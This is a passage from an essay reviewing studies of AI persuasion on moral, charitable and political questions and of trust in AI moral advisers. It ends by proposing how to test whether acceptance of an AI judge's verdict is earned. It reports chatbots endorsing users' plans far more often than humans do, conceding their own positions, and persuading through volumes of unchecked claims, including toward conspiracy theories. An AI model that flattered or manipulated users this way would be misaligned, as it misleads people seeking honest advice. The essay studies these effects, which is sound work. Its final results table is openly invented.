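*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. The researchers assigned 266 Americans to controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS or whether high schools should require community service. GPT-4o argued against each person's view for at least ten minutes, and they concluded that people's opinions barely shifted.

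But their comparison group also encountered an opposing argument, in a statement generated by AI, and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after people read the statement, 0.87 after a conversation, and 0.93 after a conversation with a chatbot that knew the person's background and general views. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. So the experiment didn't detect any advantage of live conversation over reading, but it can't show that neither has an effect.

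Even those averages are a poor measure of persuasion, because they ignore the direction of change. Someone who moved one point towards the opposing view counts the same as someone who moved one point away from it, and random variation also raises the average.

The chatbot changed its position more than people changed theirs. It started on the opposite side and moved towards the person by 1.2 points on the same scale, or by 1.5 points when it had personal information. This may be one reason why conversation did no better than the page of text, since an argument isn't tested fairly when its advocate concedes half of it after a few objections.

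### Advice about real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in a real decision about giving. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers didn't tell the AI to persuade anyone.

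On average, people pledged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet people rated the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice (d = 0.91) and the AI more trustworthy (d = 0.92). People can evidently find an adviser convincing without changing their plans, particularly if the adviser agrees with them. The AI endorsed people's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

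When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an amount about two thirds of the time, averaging £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. Giving away the whole prize is close to what Singer's principle requires, but participants rarely had to consider doing so because the AI adapted its advice to them before they could reject the idea.

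An AI instructed to persuade can raise donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 (a model from Anthropic), to a professional fundraiser or to an AI about an unrelated subject. Afterwards, they could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The persuasive AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect either effect.

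The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Such facts also helped the written arguments in Schwitzgebel's research, and in both cases the conclusion was hardly counterintuitive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compares donation appeals by AI and by people, and according to its title, the AI's appeals did better. It also cites a 2024 preprint by White and colleagues, in which people gave more after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after one about an unrelated topic.

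### Petitions, pigs and people who already agree

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with nearly 15,000 people in Britain. One petition, from Compassion in World Farming, called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs. Others concerned nuclear war, child poverty and the right of asylum seekers to work. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

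The conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with conversations on neutral topics. The effects were fairly similar across the petitions. This is better evidence about persuading people on animal issues than *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), in which AI models played both the persuader and the meat eater. But signing a petition about pigs is much easier than giving up bacon, and someone can sign it while rejecting Rachels' conclusion.

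The AI also increased signing mostly among people who already supported the petition, so much of the increase in signatures came from people acting on a view they already held. It changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and they matter more to the question of whether arguments can move people toward counterintuitive conclusions. The average change in support for the petitions was only about 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

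The instructions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue did well at changing opinions, but it raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of techniques that included emotional appeals and concrete plans for action. The effects on opinion and signing correlated at only 0.18 across eight sets of instructions, and at 0.05 across 15 conditions in the earlier experiment. A moderate correlation could have gone undetected, because there were so few conditions and their effects on signing were fairly similar. Still, the pattern fits the hints from Riverside and from Lindauer's experiment that behaviour can change without a change in opinion.

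### What carries over from factual disputes

The best-known research on AI persuasion is about facts and politics. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that personalised conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues found that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that supplying a lot of information was the most effective strategy for changing political opinions.

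Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories, so changing someone's mind in a conversation doesn't show that the persuader had the better case or that the person was following good evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and skilled human persuaders argue for British policy positions, without telling people which they were talking to. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a neutral conversation did, compared with about 8 points more for elite debaters. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. Some opponents would have switched anyway through regression to the mean, but that applies to both kinds of persuader, so it can't explain the AI's lead.

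The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. People were very bad at noticing which persuaders made things up.

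People who change their minds because of many claims they can't check may have met one claim that mattered to them, or they may have taken the number of claims as a sign that the case was strong. Either way, they haven't weighed the claims and found them good. The data don't show which explanation is right. The limit on the AI also changed the length, speed and content of its messages, so the number of claims might not be what made the difference.

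Even so, these results suggest which moral arguments AI might be good at making. Singer relies partly on factual premises about aid, and Rachels on factual premises about farms, and a chatbot can supply plenty of information about both. It can offer far less support for their moral premises. Additional facts are even less useful in the Julie and Mark and footbridge cases, where the story stipulates everything that matters. If AI persuades people only by giving them information, conversations about such cases should have little effect.

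Yet the conversations that Lyu and colleagues studied had large effects on people's judgments about dilemmas of this kind. When Tamura and colleagues tested counterarguments from ChatGPT, slightly more people reversed their verdict on the footbridge dilemma than on the switch dilemma. The researchers had predicted the opposite, on the view that strong emotions resist argument. People can evidently change a moral verdict without learning any new facts about the case.

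They may have done so because a principle struck them as right once the chatbot had applied it to 20 cases, or because they deferred to a confident adviser. Neither team included a chatbot that stated its verdict without giving an argument. The experiments on written advice made that comparison and found that reasons added little. Deference might be even stronger in a conversation, since people who raise an objection and get a fluent reply may assume the reply is good.

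Two weeks is also a short follow-up by the standards of the political research. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on policy opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect was still larger than that of the human persuaders, and it is hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers. But about 85% of the original effect had gone, and a follow-up after two weeks could have missed most of that decline.

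## Surveys of trust in advisers who give unpopular moral verdicts

People may accept a chatbot's advice to push a stranger off a footbridge and still think less of the chatbot for giving it. Landes and colleagues found that lower trust in an adviser did not make its advice less persuasive, but trust probably affects whom people ask for advice.

### People who would push the stranger

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), Everett, Pizarro and Crockett showed 195 Americans two people's answers to the footbridge dilemma. One person would push a stranger off the bridge because five lives are worth more than one. The other refused because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants rated the person who refused about one standard deviation more trustworthy.

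They also acted on this opinion when money was at stake. In a trust game, a player can send some of a small sum to a partner, the experimenters multiply that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. When 144 people played for real money, they sent 59 per cent of the sum to partners who had refused to push and 40 per cent to partners who would push.

Disagreement alone doesn't seem to explain the distrust. About seven in ten participants opposed pushing, but the minority who favoured it showed no consistent preference for partners who agreed with them. Each experiment had only about 40 to 60 people in this minority, so a modest preference could have gone unnoticed. Violence doesn't fully explain the gap in trust either. The gap narrowed only to 67 per cent against 56 when the dilemma involved dropping the stranger through a trapdoor instead of pushing him.

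In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests that one reason for the distrust is that someone who will break a rule when the consequences favour it might also break one when dealing with you. That is a sensible worry about a business partner, but it has little bearing on whether pushing is right.

Admitting that the choice was hard helped a little. Among 292 people, those whose partner had found the decision to push very difficult judged the partner less harshly than those whose partner had found it very easy (d = 0.55), but they did not send significantly more money.

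The FORRT atlas's entry for *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records one successful replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023), they and Chandrashekar argued that the tendency to trust deontologists more has exceptions.

### Harming some people and helping strangers

Utilitarianism departs from common intuitions in two main ways. It permits harming an innocent person when this produces the best total outcome, which psychologists call instrumental harm. It also demands impartial beneficence, giving strangers' interests the same weight as one's own or one's family's, as in Singer's conclusion about famine. People who accept one of these ideas are only slightly more likely to accept the other, so endorsing one could reduce trust in an adviser even if endorsing the other does not.

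*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 people. Participants thought that someone who put the greater good before special obligations would make a worse friend but a better political leader, according to *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025).

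Myers and Everett also describe a much larger experiment, which Everett and a new team published in 2021. About 23,000 people in 22 countries judged political leaders who took positions on the pandemic. Leaders lost trust if they endorsed instrumental harm, for example by supporting mandatory tracing devices. They gained trust if they wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good instead of giving it to their own citizens first. Both effects appeared in people's behaviour and in their ratings.

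This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to defend impartial conclusions in public. But people expect leaders to be impartial, at least among citizens, and a leader who sends medicine abroad isn't asking each listener to make a personal sacrifice, such as giving up new clothes. Mandatory tracing is also a far milder harm than killing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to a leader who endorsed sacrificing someone's life.

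### The same advice from a human and from an AI

Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first two, with 2,038 participants, some people read advice from human experts and others the same advice from AI advisers. Everyone saw two advisers, one who gave a utilitarian answer to one dilemma and one who gave a non-utilitarian answer to another. Each adviser added a stock justification, for example that killing one person would "bring about better consequences overall".

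People trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and blamed others more for following the AI's advice. The gap in trust was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations in both studies, according to a rough calculation from the published statistics. People still tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

The trust penalty for utilitarian advice varied with the kind of case. Some dilemmas involved killing as a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas into a room with one person in it. Others involved killing as a means, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. The impartial cases had no victim. In one, a father must decide whether to give his savings to an effective charity overseas or towards a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The table shows what participants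 favoured before reading any advice, and how much they trusted utilitarian advisers compared with the others.

| Case | Favoured the utilitarian option | Favoured the other option | Trust in utilitarian advisers | Trust after allowing for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 70% | 18% | Higher | Lower |
| Harm as a means (first study) | 42% | 46% | Lower | Lower |
| Harm as a means (second study) | 45% | 47% | Lower | Lower |
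| Impartial help | 22% | 67% | Lower | No clear difference |

Most participants rejected the utilitarian verdict only in the impartial cases, and there the loss of trust seems to come from disagreement alone. In the cases of harm as a means, opinion was almost evenly divided, yet utilitarian advisers still lost trust, even when Myers and Everett accounted for whether each participant agreed with the advice. Recommending killing therefore seems to reduce trust in an adviser beyond the effect of disagreement, in a way that recommending generosity to strangers does not.

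Some of the published figures for this analysis can't be right. For the impartial cases, the article's table gives an F statistic of 74.5 with a p-value of 0.86, although an F that large would mean a p-value far below 0.001. The article's text and the near-zero estimated effect both support the version in the table above, but a reanalysis of the public data would be worthwhile.

If disagreement explains the loss of trust in the impartial cases, an adviser who persuades people with an argument might also regain their trust. But participants recorded their own opinions before they saw the advice, so the study can't show what happens to trust when an adviser changes someone's mind.

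### What people expect from an AI adviser

Myers and Everett asked people whether they expected an adviser, human or AI, to share their view on a different moral problem. People who agreed with a human's advice tended to expect further agreement, but those who agreed with an AI's advice were less inclined to. The evidence for this difference was modest in the first study (p = 0.03) and strong in the second. Myers and Everett infer that people are more likely to regard good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI. One persuasive verdict may therefore increase trust in an AI less than it would in a person.

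People also expected AI to be utilitarian. In the second study, they were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. This expectation may reduce the penalty for an AI that recommends a sacrifice. After allowing for participants' agreement with the advice, the penalty for endorsing harm as a means was larger for human advisers than for AI advisers, although the first study found no significant difference. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) cites several experiments in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. Myers and Everett suggest that AI could usefully raise options that people are reluctant to mention because others might think less of them.

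The last two studies tested whether people distrust AI because they think it is erratic. In the larger one, 377 people read about James, whose office will blow up unless he kills a colleague at random. In the original version this saves five others. One variation raised the number saved to about 1,000, and another replaced James with a woman called Julie. Participants compared four advisers without knowing whether they were human:

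- one always recommended the killing
- one never did
- one recommended it only to save 1,000 people
- one recommended it only when the killer was Julie

People most trusted the adviser who never recommended killing and least trusted the one who changed the verdict for Julie. Nearly half picked the adviser who always recommended killing as the most likely to be an AI, so people seem to expect rigid utilitarianism from an AI more than erratic judgment.

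The data only partly support Myers and Everett's conclusion that people trust consistent advisers more than advisers who change their verdict, even for a good reason. People's trust in the adviser who always recommended killing did not differ significantly from their trust in the one whose verdict depended on the number of lives at stake. People may have trusted the top-rated adviser mainly for refusing to recommend killing. Still, it is a little discouraging that advisers gained no clear advantage in trust by responding to a morally relevant fact rather than ignoring it.

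### Moral explanations without a named author

Other researchers have found that people rate AI's moral reasoning above that of humans. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates. Participants didn't know that AI was involved, and only seven guessed that it was.

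Participants judged GPT-4's passages to be more intelligent, rational and fair than the student's, and their author to be more trustworthy and virtuous. The advantage was consistent but not overwhelming. Across ten pairs of passages, participants on average picked GPT-4's passage as having the more trustworthy author in about 1.5 more pairs than the student's. The two did not differ detectably in perceived compassion.

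*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the high ratings to style. Style could well matter, because GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer, and participants later cited word choice and length as clues to which passages it had written.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns, which complicates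 the comparison.

### Why the ratings and the trust surveys disagree

The two groups of studies differ in whether people know who wrote the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) measures how much that matters. The experiment used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, all published after the release of the GPT-4 model that answered them, and randomly assigned 642 people to three groups.

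| What people saw | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The last two groups read identical texts, so the label lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, people rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points above the AI's when they knew the sources and 0.11 points below it when they did not. This shift is 0.25 standard deviations, of the same order as the penalty Myers and Everett found.

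These results conflict less than they seem to, because Myers and Everett changed the label on the same text, while Aharoni, Dillion and their colleagues hid the label and compared different texts. An AI can write better advice than a person and still lose some of readers' trust when they learn that it is an AI.

The jump from 27 to 47 per cent is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues had predicted that people would warm to AI advice after seeing how good it was, but they acknowledge that a change of question may explain some of the jump. They asked the first group whose advice they would prefer to receive and the other two groups which advice was more useful. People can admire a text without wanting advice from its author. After learning that a chatbot had written half of the passages they had rated, Aharoni's participants put their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at only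 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The verdicts differed too. Aharoni's passages explained, for example, why it is wrong to rob someone at gunpoint, which readers already believed. The newspaper dilemmas are harder, but they concern matters such as infidelity or moving someone's unattended beach gear, and an adviser can answer them tactfully without recommending anything repellent. High ratings for such answers don't show that people would admire an equally well-written case for smothering the baby.

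### Whether a better argument protects trust

An unpopular verdict can lower trust in an adviser much more than an AI label does. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated advisers' reliability at 73 out of 100 when the advice was altruistic and 35 when it was selfish. The gap between the philosopher and ChatGPT was far smaller. But the selfish arguments also seemed weaker, so the low ratings could reflect the verdict, the reasoning or both.

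To separate these, researchers would have to give people strong and weak arguments for the same unpopular verdict and measure their trust in the adviser. None of these studies does this for a verdict people find repellent. Myers and Everett used one stock justification for each position, and the studies comparing AI and human texts did not vary the quality of the argument for a fixed verdict.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Landes and colleagues had a chatbot give selfish advice with good, absurd or no reasons. Participants trusted the chatbot most after good reasons and least after absurd ones, and the type of reason accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in trust. But the published test compares all three groups at once, so it doesn't show whether people trusted the chatbot more when it gave good reasons than when it gave none. Much of the effect may come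 from the absurd reasons, which involved sentient laptops. The advice, to sell a laptop to a stranger instead of an uncle, was also only mildly objectionable, and an adviser who defends a killing may lose far more trust.

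## When acceptance of an AI's moral verdict would be earned

Ruth has $200 to give away. A charity shows her a photograph of Amina, a girl who is losing her sight and needs a $200 operation. An AI judge, an AI system that gives verdicts on moral questions and argues for them, tells Ruth to send the money to another clinic, where the same operation costs $100 and her gift would save the sight of two children. She will never see their faces or learn their names. At first Ruth thinks it would be heartless to turn Amina away, but after talking with the judge for ten minutes, she pays for the two children's operations.

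Ruth is fictional, and the named-victim studies leave it unclear how many real donors would share her first reaction. Suppose that most would, which makes the verdict counterintuitive. The judge argues for it as follows:

1. All three children need the operation equally and would benefit equally.
2. Amina's photograph doesn't make her sight matter more than theirs.
3. When people have equally strong claims to help, it is better to help two of them than one.
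4. So Ruth should pay for the two children.

Ruth's acceptance is earned if she has weighed these reasons and found them good, but not if she would have gone along with almost anything the judge recommended. The clinic gets $200 in both cases, so her choice alone doesn't show whether her acceptance was earned.

### The symmetry problem

A judge set to favour Amina could have argued just as fluently. It could have told Ruth that she has seen this girl's need and can't now act as if she hadn't, and that tossing a coin would be fairer to the three children than letting the larger group win automatically. Researchers have used chatbots to move people towards opposite verdicts on the same dilemmas. If the system would have persuaded Ruth of either verdict, its success in persuading her is no evidence that the two children were the right choice.

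Bayes' rule makes this exact. For an observer who learns only that the judge persuaded someone,

odds that the verdict is right = earlier odds × P(persuades, if right) / P(persuades, if wrong)

If the judge persuades 60 per cent of donors whether its verdict is right or wrong, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If it persuades 60 per cent when it is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong, the fraction is 1.5. An observer who gave the verdict a 25 per cent chance of being right (odds of 1 to 3) should then raise this to 33 per cent (1 to 2). But measuring these two rates requires a set of moral questions whose answers are already known.

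The judge's verdict could still be right, and its argument good, despite the symmetry problem. If Ruth checks the four steps and finds them sound, they give her a reason to accept the conclusion. If the judge is good at choosing which side to argue for, its choice is also some evidence, but that evidence was available before it persuaded anyone, and the number of donors it persuades doesn't add to it.

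### Tests of whether the reasons mattered

If reasons change people's minds, good arguments should persuade more people than bad ones. But outperforming an absurd argument isn't enough to show this because, as Landes and colleagues concluded, people may screen out obvious nonsense without weighing anything else. A donor who does this will reject advice from fortune-telling squirrels but accept any argument that sounds sane. A harder test would use a bad argument that sounds reasonable, such as the argument that two children have more relatives than one, so the charity will receive more thanks.

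This test applies to groups. To find out about Ruth herself, one could ask her to restate the judge's reasons and apply them to new cases. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives a useful list of what this involves. On her account, someone who understands why a moral claim is true can:

- follow another person's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- draw the conclusion from the reasons
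- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, where the reasons differ somewhat
- give the right reasons when told the conclusion
- give the right reasons when told the conclusion of a similar case

The similar cases best show whether Ruth has understood the judge's argument. Suppose a pictured child will die without treatment, while two unnamed children have mild eczema. If Ruth has understood the argument, she will help the pictured child, because the claims are no longer equally strong. If she has only learned that the judge prefers unnamed children, she may wrongly help the two with eczema.

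Passing the test doesn't guarantee understanding. Hills counts something as understanding only if the claim is true, but a person can explain and apply a false principle well. Someone could pass every part of the test after talking with the judge that favoured Amina. A donor might also fail the parts about explaining while seeing correctly what matters, if Mercier and Sperber are right that people can have sound intuitions they can't put into words.

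An earned change of mind should also survive the best counterargument, or give way only to a better reason. Keeping a verdict isn't enough, because people also defend their decisions out of stubbornness. It helps to vary the order of the arguments. If 60 per cent of donors choose the two children when the case for Amina comes last, and 58 per cent when it comes first, their final verdicts hardly depend on the order. If the figures were 30 and 75 per cent, many donors would be following whichever argument they heard last. The same system should argue both sides, since a weak opponent would make the first argument look better than it is.

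### Deliberation as a benchmark

These tests show whether people responded to reasons, but not which direction of change is better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark for direction, which compares a chatbot's influence with the results of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The idea is that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

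The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and to one of 12 topics. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

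The two sets of changes tended to go in the same direction, both for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). These p-values are evidence that the link is real, but they don't measure its strength. People who had talked about travel showed no such link, so answering the questions twice or merely chatting with an AI doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated some, such as GPT-5, as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

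The polls brought people's opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations it rose by about 0.1, although the difference from the travel group could be chance (p = 0.07). The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter people's existing views more than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

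So average opinion can move in the same direction for different reasons. A bare recommendation could score well on this benchmark if it happened to favour what deliberation favours. The questions in *DeliberationBench* are also about policy, such as a wealth tax or a holiday on election day, and more than half concern chatbots. To use the method on Ruth's case, researchers would have to poll donors, brief them on what operations cost, and have philosophers argue for each side. If the donors moved towards the two children, a judge would score well for pushing people the same way and badly for pushing them towards Amina.

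Deliberation can preserve an error that everyone shares. Hewitt and colleagues admit that experts have to choose what goes into the briefings, and that no choice is completely neutral. A poll held in a slaveholding society would have sampled its citizens and left enslaved people out of the discussion. Discussion can correct a mistake that comes from missing facts or from never having met the other side, but it is much less likely to correct a premise that the participants, the experts and the briefing's writers all accept.

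This is a serious problem for judging counterintuitive conclusions, because most people initially oppose them. If an AI judge were right where nearly everyone is wrong, the benchmark could count its influence as harmful. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model might sometimes influence people for the better where a poll would not, and they recommend investigating large differences individually. That seems right. Agreement with a deliberative poll is modest evidence for a verdict, and disagreement is a reason to examine the arguments rather than reject the verdict.

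### Understanding and the risk of doing wrong

If the judge is better than Ruth at moral questions, perhaps she could just do as it recommends, without weighing the reasons herself. Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony, and they disagree about whether it would be a mistake.

Hills begins with someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. It seems fine for them to take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but odd to take it on whether eating them is wrong. Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge this way. But a bare recommendation usually can't give them moral understanding, which requires abilities that take practice, as swimming does. Without that understanding, they could do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, and Hills thinks their action would lack moral worth.

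In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell objects to deference for a different reason. A belief that someone takes on trust may not fit with their feelings and other beliefs. Ruth could pay for the two children and still feel, every time she remembers the photograph, that she has betrayed Amina. Hills replies that a person's own intuitions can fit just as poorly, and that trusting a reliable adviser may be a first step towards a more coherent view.

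In *Moral Deference* (2014), the philosopher David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this can require deferring to someone who is more likely to be right. Suppose Ruth gets 60 per cent of such choices right, the judge gets 80 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 44 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), and the judge will be right in 73 per cent of those (0.32 / 0.44). By always deferring, Ruth would cut her error rate from 40 to 20 per cent.

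Enoch agrees that deference seems fishy, and he thinks this is because we want people's moral emotions to respond to what makes an act right or wrong. We want Ruth to care about the two children's sight, not merely about doing whatever turns out to be right.

Hills and Enoch disagree less than they seem to. Hills allows that people with poor judgment may do better to follow someone else's. Her example, from the philosopher Karen Jones, is Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it and should probably believe the women who point it out. Howell also allows that the risk of doing wrong may often outweigh the value of working out the answer oneself. A donor who defers to a reliable judge may therefore do the right thing without understanding why. If the judge's record justifies the donor's trust, her acceptance is earned in a weaker sense, though the judge's argument played no part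 in it.

It is hard to show that the judge really is right 80 per cent of the time. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, use the example to show that AI can find ideas that surprise people. But the move was vindicated by Go's final score, and morality has no equivalent. Volkman and Gabriels argue that we can't know whether a machine gives the right moral answers unless we already know them ourselves. This is slightly too strong, because people can recognise a good argument they would never have thought of. But they have to weigh the reasons to recognise it, so this doesn't help someone who wants to defer to the machine without weighing them.

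*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that users should treat an AI authority's output as one reason among others and keep checking how reliable it is. If Ruth finds the arguments for Amina and for the two children about equally good, she could reasonably let the judge's verdict decide between them. But the verdict should count for little if the judge's reliability on such questions is unknown.

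### Artificial advisers and Socratic assistants

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a system that needs no answer key because it starts from the user's own values. The user tells it what matters to them, or it works out their principles from their answers to its questions. It then gathers the facts and recommends the option that best fits those principles. If Ruth tells it that every child counts equally and she wants to do as much good as possible, it will recommend the two children. If she thinks she owes more to people whose need she has witnessed, it may recommend Amina.

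The symmetry problem is much weaker here, because Ruth's values determine the verdict. But the adviser shows only that someone with her principles ought to help the two children, and she can reject the principles instead. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome this. They imagine a user who wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, and whose adviser recommends giving half their income to charity. The user might become more generous, settle for giving a third, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much. In each case, the counterintuitive advice has made the user compare their principles with their intuitions. But Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser might become a persuader, and a system that tries to change its users' principles would face the symmetry problem again.

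Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves the user too passive. Ruth could accept the recommendation without understanding how it follows from her values, and she would be no better at making the next decision if the system stopped working. They also doubt that people would often revise values that a reliable machine had just applied for them. They propose an assistant that, instead of giving verdicts, asks users why they hold a view, what they mean by a word, and whether two of their claims contradict each other. It would also correct factual mistakes and point out when a view departs from common sense, but the user would always have the first and last word.

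If Ruth said that she wanted to help Amina because Amina was going blind, the assistant might ask whether the other children were going blind too, and what she would have done if the photograph had shown one of those children instead. If she then chose the two children, she would have worked out most of the argument herself. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* supports a similar approach. It argues against Hills that testimony can provide moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential.

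Questions can steer people too. If an assistant asked Ruth how she would explain her decision to Amina, it would push her the other way without stating a verdict. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values, but someone still has to choose which questions the assistant asks first. They expect people to find the assistant more persuasive than a human partner, partly because people trust machines with a good record. If they are right, some users may defer to the assistant while believing they reasoned for themselves.

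Volkman and Gabriels think the Socratic proposal is on the right track but leaves out the disagreement between people that has produced moral progress so far. They propose several AI conversation partners, each trained in a different tradition, such as Stoicism, Buddhism or Aristotelian ethics. Ruth would then routinely hear objections to the judge's argument, which would make it harder for any one system to control what she concludes. Different traditions can still share an error, as many once did about slavery, but they are less likely to do so than copies of the same adviser.

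### An experiment with the two children

Researchers could test whether an AI judge can earn acceptance of its verdict by first asking many people to choose between Amina and the two children, with real money at stake. They would then randomly assign each person to a judge that favours the two children or one that favours Amina. Each judge would give a bare recommendation, a weak argument or a strong one, while another group would talk about travel. The same model would write all the arguments at the same length, and an independent source would confirm what the operations cost. The invented results below show how many people switched to the recommended verdict after first rejecting it and, for the travel group, how many changed their choice without a recommendation.

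| What people got | Switched to the two children | Switched to Amina |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about travel | 5% | 5% |
| Bare recommendation | 20% | 20% |
| Weak argument | 22% | 21% |
| Strong argument | 40% | 23% |

Here a bare recommendation adds 15 points in either direction, through deference, the power of suggestion or a wish to please. The strong argument adds another 20 points for the two children but only 3 for Amina. That would be good evidence that people had responded to reasons and found those for the two children better. If both strong arguments had persuaded 40 per cent, reasons would still have mattered, but the symmetry problem would remain. Researchers would need about 200 people who had first rejected the verdict in each of the four groups involved to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 20 points and 3.

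Researchers could learn more about individuals by following up a month later, without the judge. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) note that if a friend tells you it is raining, your belief depends on the friend's reliability, but if the friend points to the window, you can see for yourself. They expect people who merely follow an adviser to return to their old ways once the adviser is gone. In the follow-up, participants would explain their choice and judge new cases, including the one in which the pictured child is dying. The researchers would then tell them, truthfully, that the same system had given other participants arguments for the opposite verdict, and let them choose again with real money.

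If Ruth's change of mind was earned, she can explain why the photograph doesn't matter, she helps the dying child, and she probably still chooses the two children after learning what the judge told other people. If it was unearned, she may remember little except that the judge favoured the unnamed children, not help the dying child, and go back to Amina once she stops trusting the judge. Even someone who has weighed the reasons might become a little less confident after learning that the judge would have argued for either side, because it may have left out good objections. The researchers should therefore check whether people who read the strong argument return to their first choice less often than people who got only a recommendation.
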